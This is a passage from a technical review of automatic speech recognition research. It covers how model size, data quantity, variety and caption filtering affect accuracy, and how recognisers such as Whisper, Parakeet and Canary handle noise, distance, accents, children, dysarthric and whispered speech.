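Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, found the same pattern with other models. He fine-tuned 24 multilingual models on 82 hours of speech in 50 low-resource languages, with at most 1,000 clips per language. In short trial runs with 200 clips per language, increasing the size of Meta's Omnilingual encoder from 300 million to 1 billion parameters lowered the character error rate by 3.7 points, and increasing it to 7 billion lowered the rate by another 3.7. After full training, those gains were 1.8 and 3.0 points.

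A model's total parameter count can be misleading, because some parts of a model contribute little to recognition. Most of the 32 billion parameters in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe are in "experts", blocks of its language model that are active only a few at a time. Zolkepli found that leaving the 29.4 billion parameters in these blocks untrained worsened the result by 0.1 points, less than the difference between two runs of the same experiment. The fully trained model had a character error rate (CER) of 15.8%, compared with 14.8% for Whisper medium.

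### What larger models learn

A speech recogniser has to identify the sounds a speaker made and then choose how to write them. Chen and colleagues measured these skills separately in Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin, where one sound can be written in many ways. They scored each transcript as written, then again after converting it and the reference to a single sound-based spelling. The large models did much better than the small ones on the transcripts as written, but only slightly better after the conversion. The extra parameters had improved the choice of characters but done little for the recognition of sounds.

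This fits the results for code-switching, in which speakers mix two languages in one sentence. Chen and colleagues tested 12 languages mixed with English. Larger models made far fewer errors with some of them, mostly languages written in the Latin alphabet, such as Portuguese, but were no better with mixed Chinese and English.

In Quechua, which none of the models had trained on, size gave no clear advantage. The smallest model had a character error rate of 36.9% and the largest 41.3%. But the larger models were better at learning from examples. When given three transcribed recordings along with the audio to be transcribed, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 38.3% to 27.4%, and the smallest only to 34.5%.

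The same knowledge of language can make errors harder to spot. Chen and colleagues played the models speech in three other languages while instructing them to transcribe English. None of the resulting sentences matched what the speaker had said. Thirteen volunteers rated how much sense the output made, from 1 to 5. The smallest model scored 1.9 and the 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.8.

In translation, increasing model size sometimes turned an unusable system into a working one. The smallest model produced unintelligible output for 9 of 15 languages when translating from English. For English into German, going from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters raised BLEU from 16.6 to 28.9. But translation from Japanese into English hardly improved at any size, because the training data contained only one hour of it.

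### More of the same audio, or something new

Chen and colleagues also kept the model at 1 billion parameters and varied the data. Error rates in Korean, Polish and Dutch barely changed when they increased the data from 22,500 to 180,000 hours, drawn from the same mixture of collections. The rates fell sharply in all three languages when they added another 180,000 hours from YODAS, a collection of captioned YouTube videos.

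They conclude that more data stops helping quickly unless it is also more varied. The experiment supports this, but they ran no control with another 180,000 hours of the old mixture. The gains may also have come from YODAS containing many more hours of the languages that improved.

Ngo and colleagues found a similar plateau in English. They trained 74-million-parameter versions of Whisper's network on amounts of their web data ranging from 50,000 hours to the full million. Each model processed the same total amount of audio, so those with smaller datasets trained on the same recordings more often. Twenty times more data lowered the WER by 2.1 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones.

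Oddly, most of the gain on short recordings came from the last increase in data, which added less than a fifth more audio but brought 1.5 points. Going from 50,000 to 220,000 hours had brought 0.9 points, and the next 660,000 hours brought no gain. Chance variation between training runs could produce such a jump. The network may also be too small to use a million hours, as Ngo and colleagues acknowledge.

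New recordings help far more when there are few to begin with. In Zolkepli's experiments, models that processed the same number of clips did 9.7 points better if those clips came from a set ten times as large. With 25 clips per language, the character error rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR (0.6B) fell from 60.9% to 39.3%.

Whether more data or a larger model helps more depends on how much data there already is. *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (2026) varied both on LibriSpeech, using a network that runs the same few layers repeatedly. With 100 hours of training audio, widening the network from 384 to 1,024 numbers per position, which gives roughly seven times as many parameters, cut the error on test-clean from 11.3% to 9.0%. Training the wide network on 960 hours cut it further, to 3.4%. At this scale, an about tenfold increase in data helped much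 more than a sevenfold increase in size. Whisper's English results suggest that this advantage is mostly gone by 50,000 hours.

Synthetic speech makes it easy to add hours without adding variety. *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (2026) started with 67 hours of real Hungarian conversation and added artificial conversations made with several language models. The full set lowered the word error rate by 3.8 points. But the last batch, made with Google's Gemini, made the results slightly worse as it brought the synthetic total to 512 hours.

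### Cleaning the transcripts

Ngo and colleagues found that bad transcripts did more harm than a shortage of audio in their experiments. They first trained Whisper's smallest network (39 million parameters) on about 2 million hours of English web audio, filtered only by language. They then tried several ways of removing suspect transcripts. The error rates are averages over 14 sets of short recordings.

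| Transcripts removed | Hours left | WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,010,000 | 37.2% |
| All capitals or all lower case | 1,368,000 | 32.4% |
| With repeated lines | 1,208,000 | 22.7% |
| With repeated lines or mostly capitals | 1,140,000 | 21.9% |
| With repeated lines, mostly capitals or mostly lower case | 944,000 | 22.6% |
| Very different from a machine-made transcript | 909,000 | 20.7% |

Filtering out transcripts in which a line repeats the previous one removed 40% of the audio and lowered the error rate by 14.5 points, about seven times the gain from using 20 times more data. Ngo and colleagues explain that such repetition is typical of machine-generated captions and can misalign the text with the speech. A model trained on such captions learns to write words that aren't being spoken at that moment.

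The last filter in the table compares each uploaded transcript with a machine-made one for the same video. It drops whole transcripts that differ in more than half of the words, and single segments that differ in more than 70%. The machine-made text contains errors too, but it is accurate enough to reveal captions that belong to a different video or another part of the recording.

These ablations used only the smallest network. Ngo and colleagues also trained larger versions on the unfiltered audio, and filtering improved results at every size. The smallest model was among those that gained most, so the effect is probably weaker in larger models.

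Cleaning can also remove too much data. When Ngo and colleagues discarded lower-case transcripts along with the repeated and capitalised ones, they lost another 196,000 hours and the error rate rose by 0.7 points.

Matsuura and Mimura (2026), in *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection*, looked for the best balance between clean and varied data. They trained a CTC model on 90,000 hours of Japanese web audio, then had it transcribe the same recordings. They used the character error rate (CER) between its output and each original caption to estimate how bad the caption was. A quarter of the 72 million clips had a CER of 2.9% or less, while over 3 million had a CER of 100% or more.

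They then continued training on the clips below a chosen cut-off. A cut-off between 20% and 40% worked best and removed up to 6.4% of the errors, even though the model had already trained on all of those clips. A cut-off of 10% or lower, which left only the cleanest captions, helped much less.

A filter that compares captions with a model's output cannot distinguish a bad caption from a difficult recording. If the model mistranscribes someone speaking in a noisy street, its output will disagree with a correct caption, and a strict filter will discard the audio most useful for training. In a test on speech recorded in cafés, museums and at roadsides, further training on 500,000 clips whose captions matched the model's output perfectly raised the error rate from 37.0% to about 38%. Training instead on clips from the set with a 30% cut-off, chosen because they sounded similar to the test recordings,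 lowered it to 35.3%.

### Web audio against academic collections

Ngo and colleagues repeated OpenAI's robustness comparison with their own web-trained models. On LibriSpeech test-clean, these models had higher error rates than many of the models specialized for LibriSpeech, but they had much lower error rates on five harder sets, including recordings of meetings (AMI) and dinner parties (CHiME-6). The table adds Radford and colleagues' figures for wav2vec 2.0 on the same sets.

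| Model | Parameters | Test-clean | Average of the five harder sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech | 317 million | 2.7% | 47.2% |
| OLMoASR tiny | 39 million | 5.1% | 35.1% |
| OLMoASR large, version 2 | 1.55 billion | 2.7% | 22.7% |
| Whisper large-v1 | 1.55 billion | 2.7% | 21.6% |

Increasing OLMoASR's size by a factor of 40 lowered its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar speech together. But even the tiny version was more robust than its LibriSpeech score would suggest. This suggests that the effective robustness comes from the training data, while size improves recognition in general.

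The specialists had far fewer hours of transcribed speech, so this comparison can't show whether the amount or the variety of data made the difference. A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. Ngo and colleagues trained the same 244-million-parameter network separately on their web audio and on the English part of the OWSM data, about 113,000 hours from academic collections. They matched the total hours of audio processed, at 113,000, 226,000 and 452,000.

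The web-trained network was generally more accurate on short recordings than the network trained on academic data, though at 452,000 hours the two were within 0.2 points. The academic data included training recordings from many of the test collections, which narrows the gap. On CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which were not in the academic data, the web-trained network was more accurate and did better than predicted from its LibriSpeech score. Its lead was also clearer on long recordings, probably because academic collections consist of short clips cut from their context.

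The larger totals give the web data an advantage because the academic network had to train on the same recordings four times to reach 452,000 hours, while the web network trained on new ones throughout. At 113,000 hours, each network had trained on each of its recordings once, and the web data still gave better results on short recordings. This is the best evidence that an hour of web audio improves robustness more than an hour of academic audio, at least for a network of this size.

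Performance also depends on which web data is used. Ngo and colleagues trained three of the smaller networks on the English part of YODAS, which has 190,000 hours of YouTube audio with a mixture of human and automatic captions. At every size, their own filtered data gave lower error rates than YODAS, by up to 2.7 points.

### Interference and transfer between languages

Training on many languages can help or harm performance in each one, depending on the model's size. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper models trained on all languages and tasks with models trained only on English recognition, adjusting for the fact that only 65% of the joint models' training compute was used on English. The small joint models did worse in English than the English-only models, but the largest did slightly better, even without the adjustment.

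This fits Meta's conclusion from XLS-R that languages compete for capacity in a small network. Chen and colleagues saw signs of the same competition in their 1-billion-parameter model, which got worse in some languages as the training data grew, probably because of interference from similar languages. For example, the growing amount of Mandarin seems to have made the model worse at Cantonese.

In *Data Scale, Not Latency, Shapes Cross-Lingual Encoder Transfer in Streaming ASR*, Banfic (2026), at Microsoft, measured how long the benefit of training on other languages lasts. Banfic built two versions of a 600-million-parameter streaming speech recogniser. One used an encoder trained only on English, and the other used the same encoder after further training on about 9,000 hours of German, Spanish, French, Dutch and Italian. Banfic then fine-tuned both versions on eight European languages, one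 at a time. These are average WERs on FLEURS, which neither version was trained on.

| Hours in the new language | English encoder | Multilingual encoder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.2% | 23.0% | 4.2 |
| 250 | 21.0% | 19.3% | 1.7 |
| 500 | 17.6% | 16.9% | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 17.3% | 16.7% | 0.6 |
| 2,500 (five languages) | 11.8% | 11.6% | 0.2 |

A power law summarises the difference in percentage points after *h* hours:

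$$\Delta(h) \approx 4\left(\frac{h}{100}\right)^{-0.92}$$

Each doubling of the data therefore roughly halves the multilingual encoder's advantage. The advantage is useful for a language with 100 hours of transcripts but negligible for one with thousands.

The multilingual encoder had already trained on German, Spanish, French and Dutch, so its advantage in these four of the eight languages came partly from the extra data. That advantage averaged 6.0 points at 100 hours. It averaged 2.4 points for Portuguese, Croatian, Icelandic and Polish, which made up little or none of the encoder's earlier training data, so this figure is a better estimate of how much training on some languages helps with another.

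Training first on a closely related language does not always help more than training on a broad mixture. Banfic also fine-tuned for Croatian from a model already adapted to Polish, another Slavic language, and the result was 0.6 to 1.1 points worse on FLEURS than the plain multilingual model. Zolkepli similarly found that a model that had first learned forty of his fifty languages learned the other ten no faster.

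The number of languages may matter even when the amount of audio stays the same. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) trained small classifiers on the features of Omnilingual ASR's 7-billion-parameter encoder and tested them on a language the classifiers had not been trained on. A classifier trained on about 2,600 recordings from a single language was right 6.4% of the time, compared with 14.8% when the same number of recordings was spread over 39 languages. The task was to recognise a sentence's meaning, not transcribe it, so the result is only indirect evidence about speech recognition.

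Most of a pre-trained model's accuracy in a new language comes from its earlier training. When Zolkepli trained the same architectures on his 50 languages from random starting weights, their final CER was at least 60 points higher than that of the pre-trained versions. In the 12 languages outside every model's claimed coverage, every model started with a CER of at least 46%, and the best finished at 11.7%. But the models also lost some of their earlier ability, with the typical model's CER on English, Spanish, French and German rising by 5.7 points.

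### Encoder or decoder

Radford and colleagues proposed two tests of how much of Whisper's robustness comes from its decoder: training Whisper without a decoder, using CTC, or attaching a language model to an existing encoder such as wav2vec 2.0. No one has run the first test at Whisper's scale with Whisper's data, but later experiments are relevant to the question.

Several of these results point to the encoder. In Zolkepli's tests, Whisper and Qwen3-ASR learned the new languages nearly as well when he froze the encoder and trained only the decoder. So the encoder's features already contained most of what the decoder needed, even for languages the encoder had not been trained on. Omnilingual ASR allows a direct comparison because its CTC and LLM-ASR versions share an encoder. Before fine-tuning, their error rates on the 50 languages were almost equal, at 28.5% and 27.8%.

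Banfic located the useful layers more precisely by combining layers from the English and multilingual encoders. An encoder with the English model's lower 12 layers and the multilingual model's upper 12 did as well as the full multilingual encoder. Keeping only the bottom or middle third of the multilingual layers reduced accuracy. The lower layers, which process raw sound, seem to be much the same for any of these languages.

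With enough data, a recogniser can do without a dedicated encoder. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) fed a lightly compressed spectrogram straight into a language model. With limited public data, the system made notably more errors than one that started with a trained encoder, but the gap narrowed considerably with ten times as much audio. When data is scarce, a larger model may not make up for the lack of an encoder. In Zolkepli's experiments, Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters and no audio encoder finished behind two smaller Gemma models that have one.

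These experiments concern languages and overall accuracy. The best evidence on noise comes from *Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023), which examined how Whisper's encoder handles background sound. Engineers had generally assumed that a robust encoder filters out noise, so that a sentence produces the same features in a quiet room and on a busy street.

To check, they froze the large version of Whisper and ran 2,000 short recordings of everyday sounds, in 50 classes, through it. At each layer of the encoder, they trained a simple classifier to identify the sound from the features alone. The classifiers would have failed if Whisper had discarded the noise, but they did better than the same classifiers attached to other recognisers. Information about the sound faded towards the deeper layers of the other recognisers but was still present in Whisper's last layer. A classifier that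 combined all the layers identified 90.2% of the sounds correctly with Whisper, 82.2% with HuBERT, another self-supervised model from Meta, and 78.5% with the version of wav2vec 2.0 trained on more varied audio.

Gong and colleagues then mixed the same sounds into LibriSpeech recordings. Whisper's error rate rose less than the other models', and it tended to rise less for sounds that the classifier could identify well from Whisper's features. Whisper was robust to hardly any sounds that the classifier could not identify, though the classifier could identify some that Whisper was not robust to, mostly noises that overlap heavily with speech. Gong and colleagues infer that Whisper encodes the type of noise and uses that information when transcribing the speech.

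If so, the decoder must help separate speech from noise, since the encoder's output contains both. But the evidence is correlational. Gong and colleagues did not test whether removing the noise information from the features made transcription worse, and training on varied audio could have produced both abilities independently. They also caution that filtering out noise may still be better for models trained on little data.

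Larger versions of Whisper, which was trained on audio from the web, resisted the added sounds better than smaller ones. But even the base version, with 74 million parameters, was more robust than a HuBERT model with 964 million parameters that was trained on audiobooks.

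## Performance under noise, distance, accents and unusual voices

Gong and colleagues tested Whisper on audiobooks mixed with everyday sounds. In real use, recognisers must also handle echo, distant microphones and voices unlike a narrator's. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested more than twenty English models on *Speech Robust Bench*, which covers many such difficulties across 114 conditions.

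### The 114 conditions

Most test conditions start with clean audiobooks or TED talks, which a program then degrades, usually at four levels of severity. It adds background sounds, music, other voices or white noise, and simulates echo and the acoustics of particular rooms. It also applies processing common in online media, such as filtering, resampling and changes of speed or pitch. Shah and colleagues give the noise levels as 10 to 40 dB in their text but 0 to 30 dB in their list of settings, so it is unclear how harsh the worst noise was.

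Other conditions use real recordings. The distance recordings come from CHiME-6 dinner parties and AMI meetings, each recorded with one microphone on the speaker and another elsewhere in the room. The accent recordings are 640 clear Common Voice clips of people with accents other than American. Another condition uses synthetic voices. Shah and colleagues also tested deliberately crafted interference, and the models that performed best under ordinary noise generally did not perform best under this interference.

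The basic score for a condition *s* is the WER degradation (WERD), the number of points by which the error rate rises:

$$\mathrm{WERD}_s = \mathrm{WER}(\text{speech in condition } s) - \mathrm{WER}(\text{clean speech})$$

The harshest conditions would dominate a plain average, so Shah and colleagues divide each WERD by an estimate of how much the condition damages the sound. They get this estimate from two programs that predict human ratings of audio quality. A five-point rise in errors then counts for more on a slightly muffled recording than on a very noisy one.

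This weighting works better for noise than for accents. The rating programs measure sound quality, not pronunciation, so they score clearly recorded accented speech as easy. The division then roughly triples the penalty for errors on accented speech.

### The most robust model and the most accurate one

Whisper large-v2 had the best weighted average in English, at 13.0. NVIDIA's Parakeet followed with 15.0 and Whisper medium with 15.4. Canary, which led the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time, came fifth with 17.5, while Whisper large-v2 was tenth there. The large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on LibriSpeech scored 42.4.

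These scores measure how much a model's performance degrades, not its total error rate. Adding each unweighted degradation to the model's error rate on clean LibriSpeech gives an ordinary WER. The first four rows are for LibriSpeech recordings.

| Condition | Whisper large-v2 | Parakeet (1.1B) | Canary (1B) | wav2vec 2.0 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.9% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Background noise | 5.9% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 17.4% |
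| Echo and room acoustics | 6.9% | 9.6% | 11.0% | 24.8% |
| Speed, pitch and other effects | 5.5% | 5.3% | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| Accented English | 7.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% | 23.0% |
| Meetings, near microphone | 19.8% | 18.6% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Meetings, far microphone | 33.2% | 37.5% | 33.4% | 62.6% |
| Dinner parties, near microphone | 25.5% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 64.7% |
| Dinner parties, far microphone | 52.5% | 57.5% | 57.3% | 89.9% |

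Background noise raises Whisper's error rate by fewer points than Parakeet's, but Parakeet still makes fewer errors. Part of Parakeet's lead comes from formatting, because Shah and colleagues removed only punctuation and capitals before scoring. With OpenAI's own normaliser, Whisper's error rate on clean LibriSpeech falls from 3.9% to 2.7%. After allowing for this, the two models perform similarly in noise and on accents. Whisper's clearest advantages are on speech recorded in echoing rooms and at dinner parties. Shah and colleagues suggest that its web training audio included film soundtracks, music and many kinds of room, which public speech collections may lack.

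Distance reduces accuracy more than anything else in the table. At dinner parties, switching to a microphone elsewhere in the room roughly doubles Whisper's error, and no model in the table then gets even half the words right. Part of the increase comes from other guests talking at the same time, because a distant microphone picks them up almost as loudly as the speaker.

The noise conditions used recordings with noise added afterwards by software, as did OpenAI's and Meta's own noise tests. For *A Semi-spontaneous Dutch Speech Dataset for Speech Enhancement and Speech Recognition*, de Groot, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 80 people talking in noisy public buildings. Five of the eight recognisers they tested had a WER below 22%. Cleaning the audio with noise-reduction software before recognition did not help. This fits Gong and colleagues' suggestion that a recogniser can make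 use of background sound. Another possible explanation is that noise-reduction software can damage the speech itself.

### Model size and training data

Within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, larger models were more robust. Across all the models tested, the amount of training data had little influence on robustness. Canary, with a billion parameters and 85,000 hours of audio, scored 17.5 (lower is better), while Whisper base, with 74 million parameters and 680,000 hours, scored 33.6. Shah and colleagues conclude that a large dataset does not make a small model robust.

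The evidence about data is weaker than the evidence about model size. Nine of the models are versions of Whisper trained on nearly the same number of hours, and the hours counted for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are mostly untranscribed audiobooks. Comparing hours alone also ignores the variety of the data, which Ngo and colleagues' experiments suggest is what matters for effective robustness.

Some smaller models were also more robust than larger ones. HuBERT large, which has 317 million parameters and was trained on 60,000 hours of audio, lost 11.6 points on LibriSpeech under ordinary audio processing such as filtering and resampling. Whisper medium, with more than twice the parameters and eleven times the training audio, lost 19.1. HuBERT large also beat HuBERT XL, which is three times its size, losing 9.1 points in white noise while HuBERT XL lost 16.3. Whisper large-v2 was slightly less robust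 than Canary to white noise, and less robust than Parakeet to white noise, audio processing and synthetic voices.

### Spanish, women and men

Whisper large-v2 was generally more robust in English than in Spanish. Background noise added 2.0 points to its error on English audiobooks and 7.4 on Spanish ones, while audio processing added 6.9 points in English and 14.1 in Spanish. But noise added 2.6 points in Dutch and 3.5 in French, so the Spanish result does not show a general weakness outside English.

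Canary had the lowest word error rate on clean Spanish audiobooks, 3.2%, but did badly on accented Spanish. Its error rate rose by 205 percentage points, compared with 2 for Whisper and 8 for Meta's MMS. An increase that large means its transcripts contained at least one extra word for every word spoken.

To compare the sexes, Shah and colleagues used a logarithm of the ratio between error rates:

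$$\log_2 \frac{\mathrm{WER}_{\text{women}}}{\mathrm{WER}_{\text{men}}}$$

A score of 0 means equal error rates for women and men, and 1 means twice as many errors for women. On average, the models did worse for women on LibriSpeech and Spanish audiobooks, and worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice and AMI. The Spanish gap was the largest, especially for Canary. The TED and AMI tests have only 16 speakers each, so a few who are hard to understand could determine which sex the models do worse for. The results show no sign of a consistent bias against either sex.

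### People against recognisers in noise

A system's error rate on noisy speech is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the same recordings people can understand. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native British English listeners with base and large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper on the same sentences. The sentences were presented at several levels of either pub noise or steady noise shaped to the frequencies of speech, and some speakers wore a cotton face mask. The listeners outperformed every system except Whisper large-v3, which matched them in pub noise and outperformed them in all other conditions.

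The sentences were hard to guess because one word rarely suggested the next. The University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* also reports that people and models made different kinds of mistakes. People who missed part of a sentence tended to write down a fragment. Whisper tended to complete the sentence with wrong words, and wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish in the hardest conditions.

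*Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) reports a similar result for non-native speakers. Of the four recognisers tested, only Whisper matched or exceeded the accuracy of human listeners, and its transcripts resembled theirs less as the noise grew louder.

*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* breaks down the errors for Arabic. The error figures are averages over all noise levels, which ranged from 10 dB below the speech to 10 dB above it.

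| Listener | Words left out | Words replaced | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 11% | 7% | 3% |
| Sighted people | 19% | 12% | 6% |
| People with hearing loss | 38% | 25% | 21% |
| Whisper | 7% | 18% | 19% |

Whisper left out fewer words than any group of people but added about three times as many as the sighted listeners did. Its total error rate was 44%, compared with 37% for the sighted listeners and 21% for the blind listeners. Readers notice a gap in a transcript more easily than a plausible wrong word, so the transcripts would not be equally useful even if their error rates were the same.

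People outperform Whisper more clearly in echoing rooms. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) tested Whisper with sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. They measured the speech reception threshold, the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener gets half the words right. By clinical standards, the largest Whisper had a mild hearing impairment on unpredictable American English sentences. Its threshold was 4.9 dB worse in German, so the speech had to be about three times as strong relative to the noise. In echoing rooms, it trailed German listeners by at least 5.9 dB, a factor of nearly four. They estimate from the difference between the languages that the same model could outperform people with normal hearing in English when there is no echo.

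People also still do better than the models on some speech that lacks ordinary sentences. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), paid listeners and recognisers transcribed New Jersey licence plates from damaged radio audio. The listeners generally did better than Google's recogniser and both versions of Whisper. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, a similar model from Microsoft, on identifying single speech sounds in noise, and the models trailed people by 12 dB, a factor of 16. Whisper's success in noise may therefore depend partly on using the rest of a sentence to predict unclear words, though no one has tested it on the Maryland task.

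### Regional and second-language accents

Developers often expect larger models to close the gaps between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* with 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, including Whisper, MMS, SeamlessM4T, Canary Qwen and Omnilingual ASR. They used eight sets of recordings from four English collections that none of the developers had used for testing. In each set, they compared mainstream American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error.

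The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish compared with southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented compared with American English in readings from *The Little Prince*. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. One was the British and Irish set, where the gap widened again with the latest models and was 9 points for Omnilingual ASR. The other was L2-Arctic, a set of English read by second-language speakers, where even the model that did best on the Vietnamese accent had a gap of 10 points.

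Newer models were sometimes much worse than older ones. On short sentences spoken with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than the Whisper model released before it. Canary Qwen, which ranks high on leaderboards, had an error rate 10 points higher on Nkore-accented speech than an earlier Whisper model. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increase in error rate across every pair of models in which the later one did worse. The average increase was larger for the minority accent in all eight sets, and significantly larger in six. It was 14.1 points for Nkore-accented English and 2.7 points for American English.

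Choosing the worst accent in each set makes the gaps look large, and the sequence mixes models with different purposes. MMS aims to cover a thousand languages, so its failure is weak evidence of how Whisper's own successors would perform. Accents with higher error rates should also show larger swings in percentage points, since a 50% rise adds 1 point to an error rate of 2% and 10 points to one of 20%. Still, a company's switch to a newer recogniser is riskier for speakers with minority accents than for Americans, and standard tests would often miss the problem. Metzger and colleagues found 61 tests on English datasets in the developers' own reports, of which only 12 considered accent diversity at all.

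Most of the accents that were recognized least accurately belonged to second-language speakers, and a Dutch study found a similar pattern. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine company systems and three of their own. The speakers were children, teenagers, older adults and non-native speakers from the Netherlands and Flanders, and one man with severe dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking. For most systems, language proficiency and the speech disorder affected accuracy more than age, sex or region did. The non-native adults were mostly beginners, so hesitation and grammar may have caused errors as well as accent. As in the English study, updates to company systems did not always improve accuracy or narrow the gaps between groups.

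Regional and ethnic varieties of a first language can still cause recognition errors. Koenecke and colleagues found in 2020 that systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft recognised white Americans' speech more accurately than Black Americans' speech, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Later results on African American English mostly come from the CORAAL interviews. Whisper large-v3 did worse on these than large-v2. CORAAL has no matching interviews with white speakers, so these results cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since 2020.

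### Children and older people

Children have higher voices than adults, and young readers hesitate and restart. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) includes roughly ten-hour test sets of children's and older adults' speech in English and Chinese, and finds that models still perform worse on these speakers.

Some of that gap may come from the speech itself. In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech*, Huisman, Popa and colleagues (2026) gave Dutch listeners and several recognisers the same recordings of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners and sometimes better, and Google's telephone model was the best of the recognisers. Huisman and colleagues call the results preliminary, and the systems' scores on the full collection differed enough from those on the selected recordings to affect the conclusions.

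Good results for children can also depend on quiet recordings. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) reports that a version of Whisper medium fine-tuned on Dutch child speech got 5.54% of words wrong on low-noise recordings of children aged 7 to 11. Its error rate was 70.37% on a second collection, which had background noise, uneven microphone quality and third-grade speakers who were still learning to read. The two collections differ in both speakers and sound, but the comparison shows that the first figure is a poor guide to accuracy in a working classroom.

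### Dysarthria

Both people and general-purpose recognisers struggle to understand severely dysarthric speech. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech* (2026), Zhang, de Groot and colleagues studied one Dutch speaker. Human listeners, Whisper large-v3, Google's Chirp 3 and Omnilingual ASR each got more than 70% of words wrong on average. Models fine-tuned on the speaker's own recordings made far fewer errors and outperformed the listeners, but their error rate remained above 23%. Recognition of spontaneous speech and longer read sentences still needs the most improvement.

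Listeners who know the speaker are harder for a recogniser to match than strangers are. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser built for one Czech speaker with dysarthria and a breathing tube in the throat. Eight strangers who transcribed 25 recordings had a character error rate of 118%, which means they added many characters that did not belong. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them reached 42%, significantly better than the personalised recogniser. That assistant knew what the speaker was likely to say and was used to listening without seeing the speaker's face.

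Two speakers cannot represent everyone with dysarthria, which varies greatly in severity. These studies also leave out people who stutter and people with aphasia, who have trouble finding or forming words after brain damage. Training a model on one person's slurred consonants may not help it handle repeated sounds or long pauses.

### Whispered speech

Whispering changes the voice but not the language. The vocal folds do not vibrate, so the sound has no pitch and resembles noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared recognisers' character error rates (CERs) on normal and whispered Mandarin. Despite its name, OpenAI's Whisper has no special ability to recognise whispered speech.

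| Recogniser | Normal speech | Whispered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.95% | 18.93% |
| Whisper large-v3, fine-tuned | 1.62% | 6.69% |
| Fun-ASR | 0.72% | 19.50% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 0.64% | 3.79% |
| Seed-ASR | 0.65% | 1.58% |
| Xu and colleagues' model | 0.63% | 1.31% |

Fun-ASR and Qwen3-ASR are almost equally accurate on normal speech, but Fun-ASR makes five times as many errors as Qwen3-ASR on whispered speech.

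Fine-tuning cut Whisper's error on whispered speech by 65%, but it also cut the error on normal speech by 59%. The error on whispered speech was 4.8 times the error on normal speech before fine-tuning and 4.1 times afterwards. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from adapting to this collection, or to read Mandarin in general, rather than to whispering.

Xu and colleagues went further by teaching a model to notice when the sound is unreliable. A small added network tries to predict the pitch of the voice at each moment. Where its prediction is poor, as it tends to be in a whisper, it assigns a low confidence *h(t)*, and the decoder gives that moment less weight:

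$$\text{score}(q, k_t) = \frac{q^{\top}k_t}{\sqrt{d}} + w\,h(t)$$

*q* represents the information the decoder needs, *k_t* describes the audio at time *t*, *d* is the length of these vectors, and *w* is a weight learned in training. The network also gives the decoder a summary of the whole recording's quality. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model gave an error of 3.98% on whispers. The moment-by-moment weighting alone lowered this to 3.45%, the summary alone to 1.84%, and both together to 1.31%.

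### What adaptation recovers and what it costs

Fine-tuning for an unusual voice can make a model worse at ordinary ones, though the loss was small in Xu and colleagues' English tests. Fine-tuning reduced Whisper's word error rate on whispered Singaporean English from 19.0% to 15.8% and on normal Singaporean English from 8.7% to 7.5%. On normal American English, the word error rate rose from 5.3% to 5.6%, although the character error rate fell slightly. Zolkepli saw larger losses in English, Spanish, French and German after fine-tuning models on 50 new languages. Such losses hardly matter for a recogniser that serves one person with dysarthria, but a company that uses one model for all its customers has to weigh them.

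Reusing a large model's features does not always reduce errors. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg trained the same Dutch network on ordinary spectrogram features and on features from Whisper large-v2's encoder. On Dutch telephone conversations, the network got 19.5% of words wrong with the spectrogram features and 27.6% with the Whisper features. Features from a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model gave 21.8%.

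Adaptation can also work without transcripts. *CPT-Boosted Wav2vec2.0* (2024) continued the self-supervised pre-training of wav2vec 2.0 on classroom recordings before fine-tuning it. The adapted model came close to or beat Whisper in most classrooms. In one where children were chattering very loudly, it did 14% better than Whisper, which mixed the background voices into the target speaker's words. Even the unadapted wav2vec 2.0 beat Whisper there, so not all of the advantage came from adaptation.

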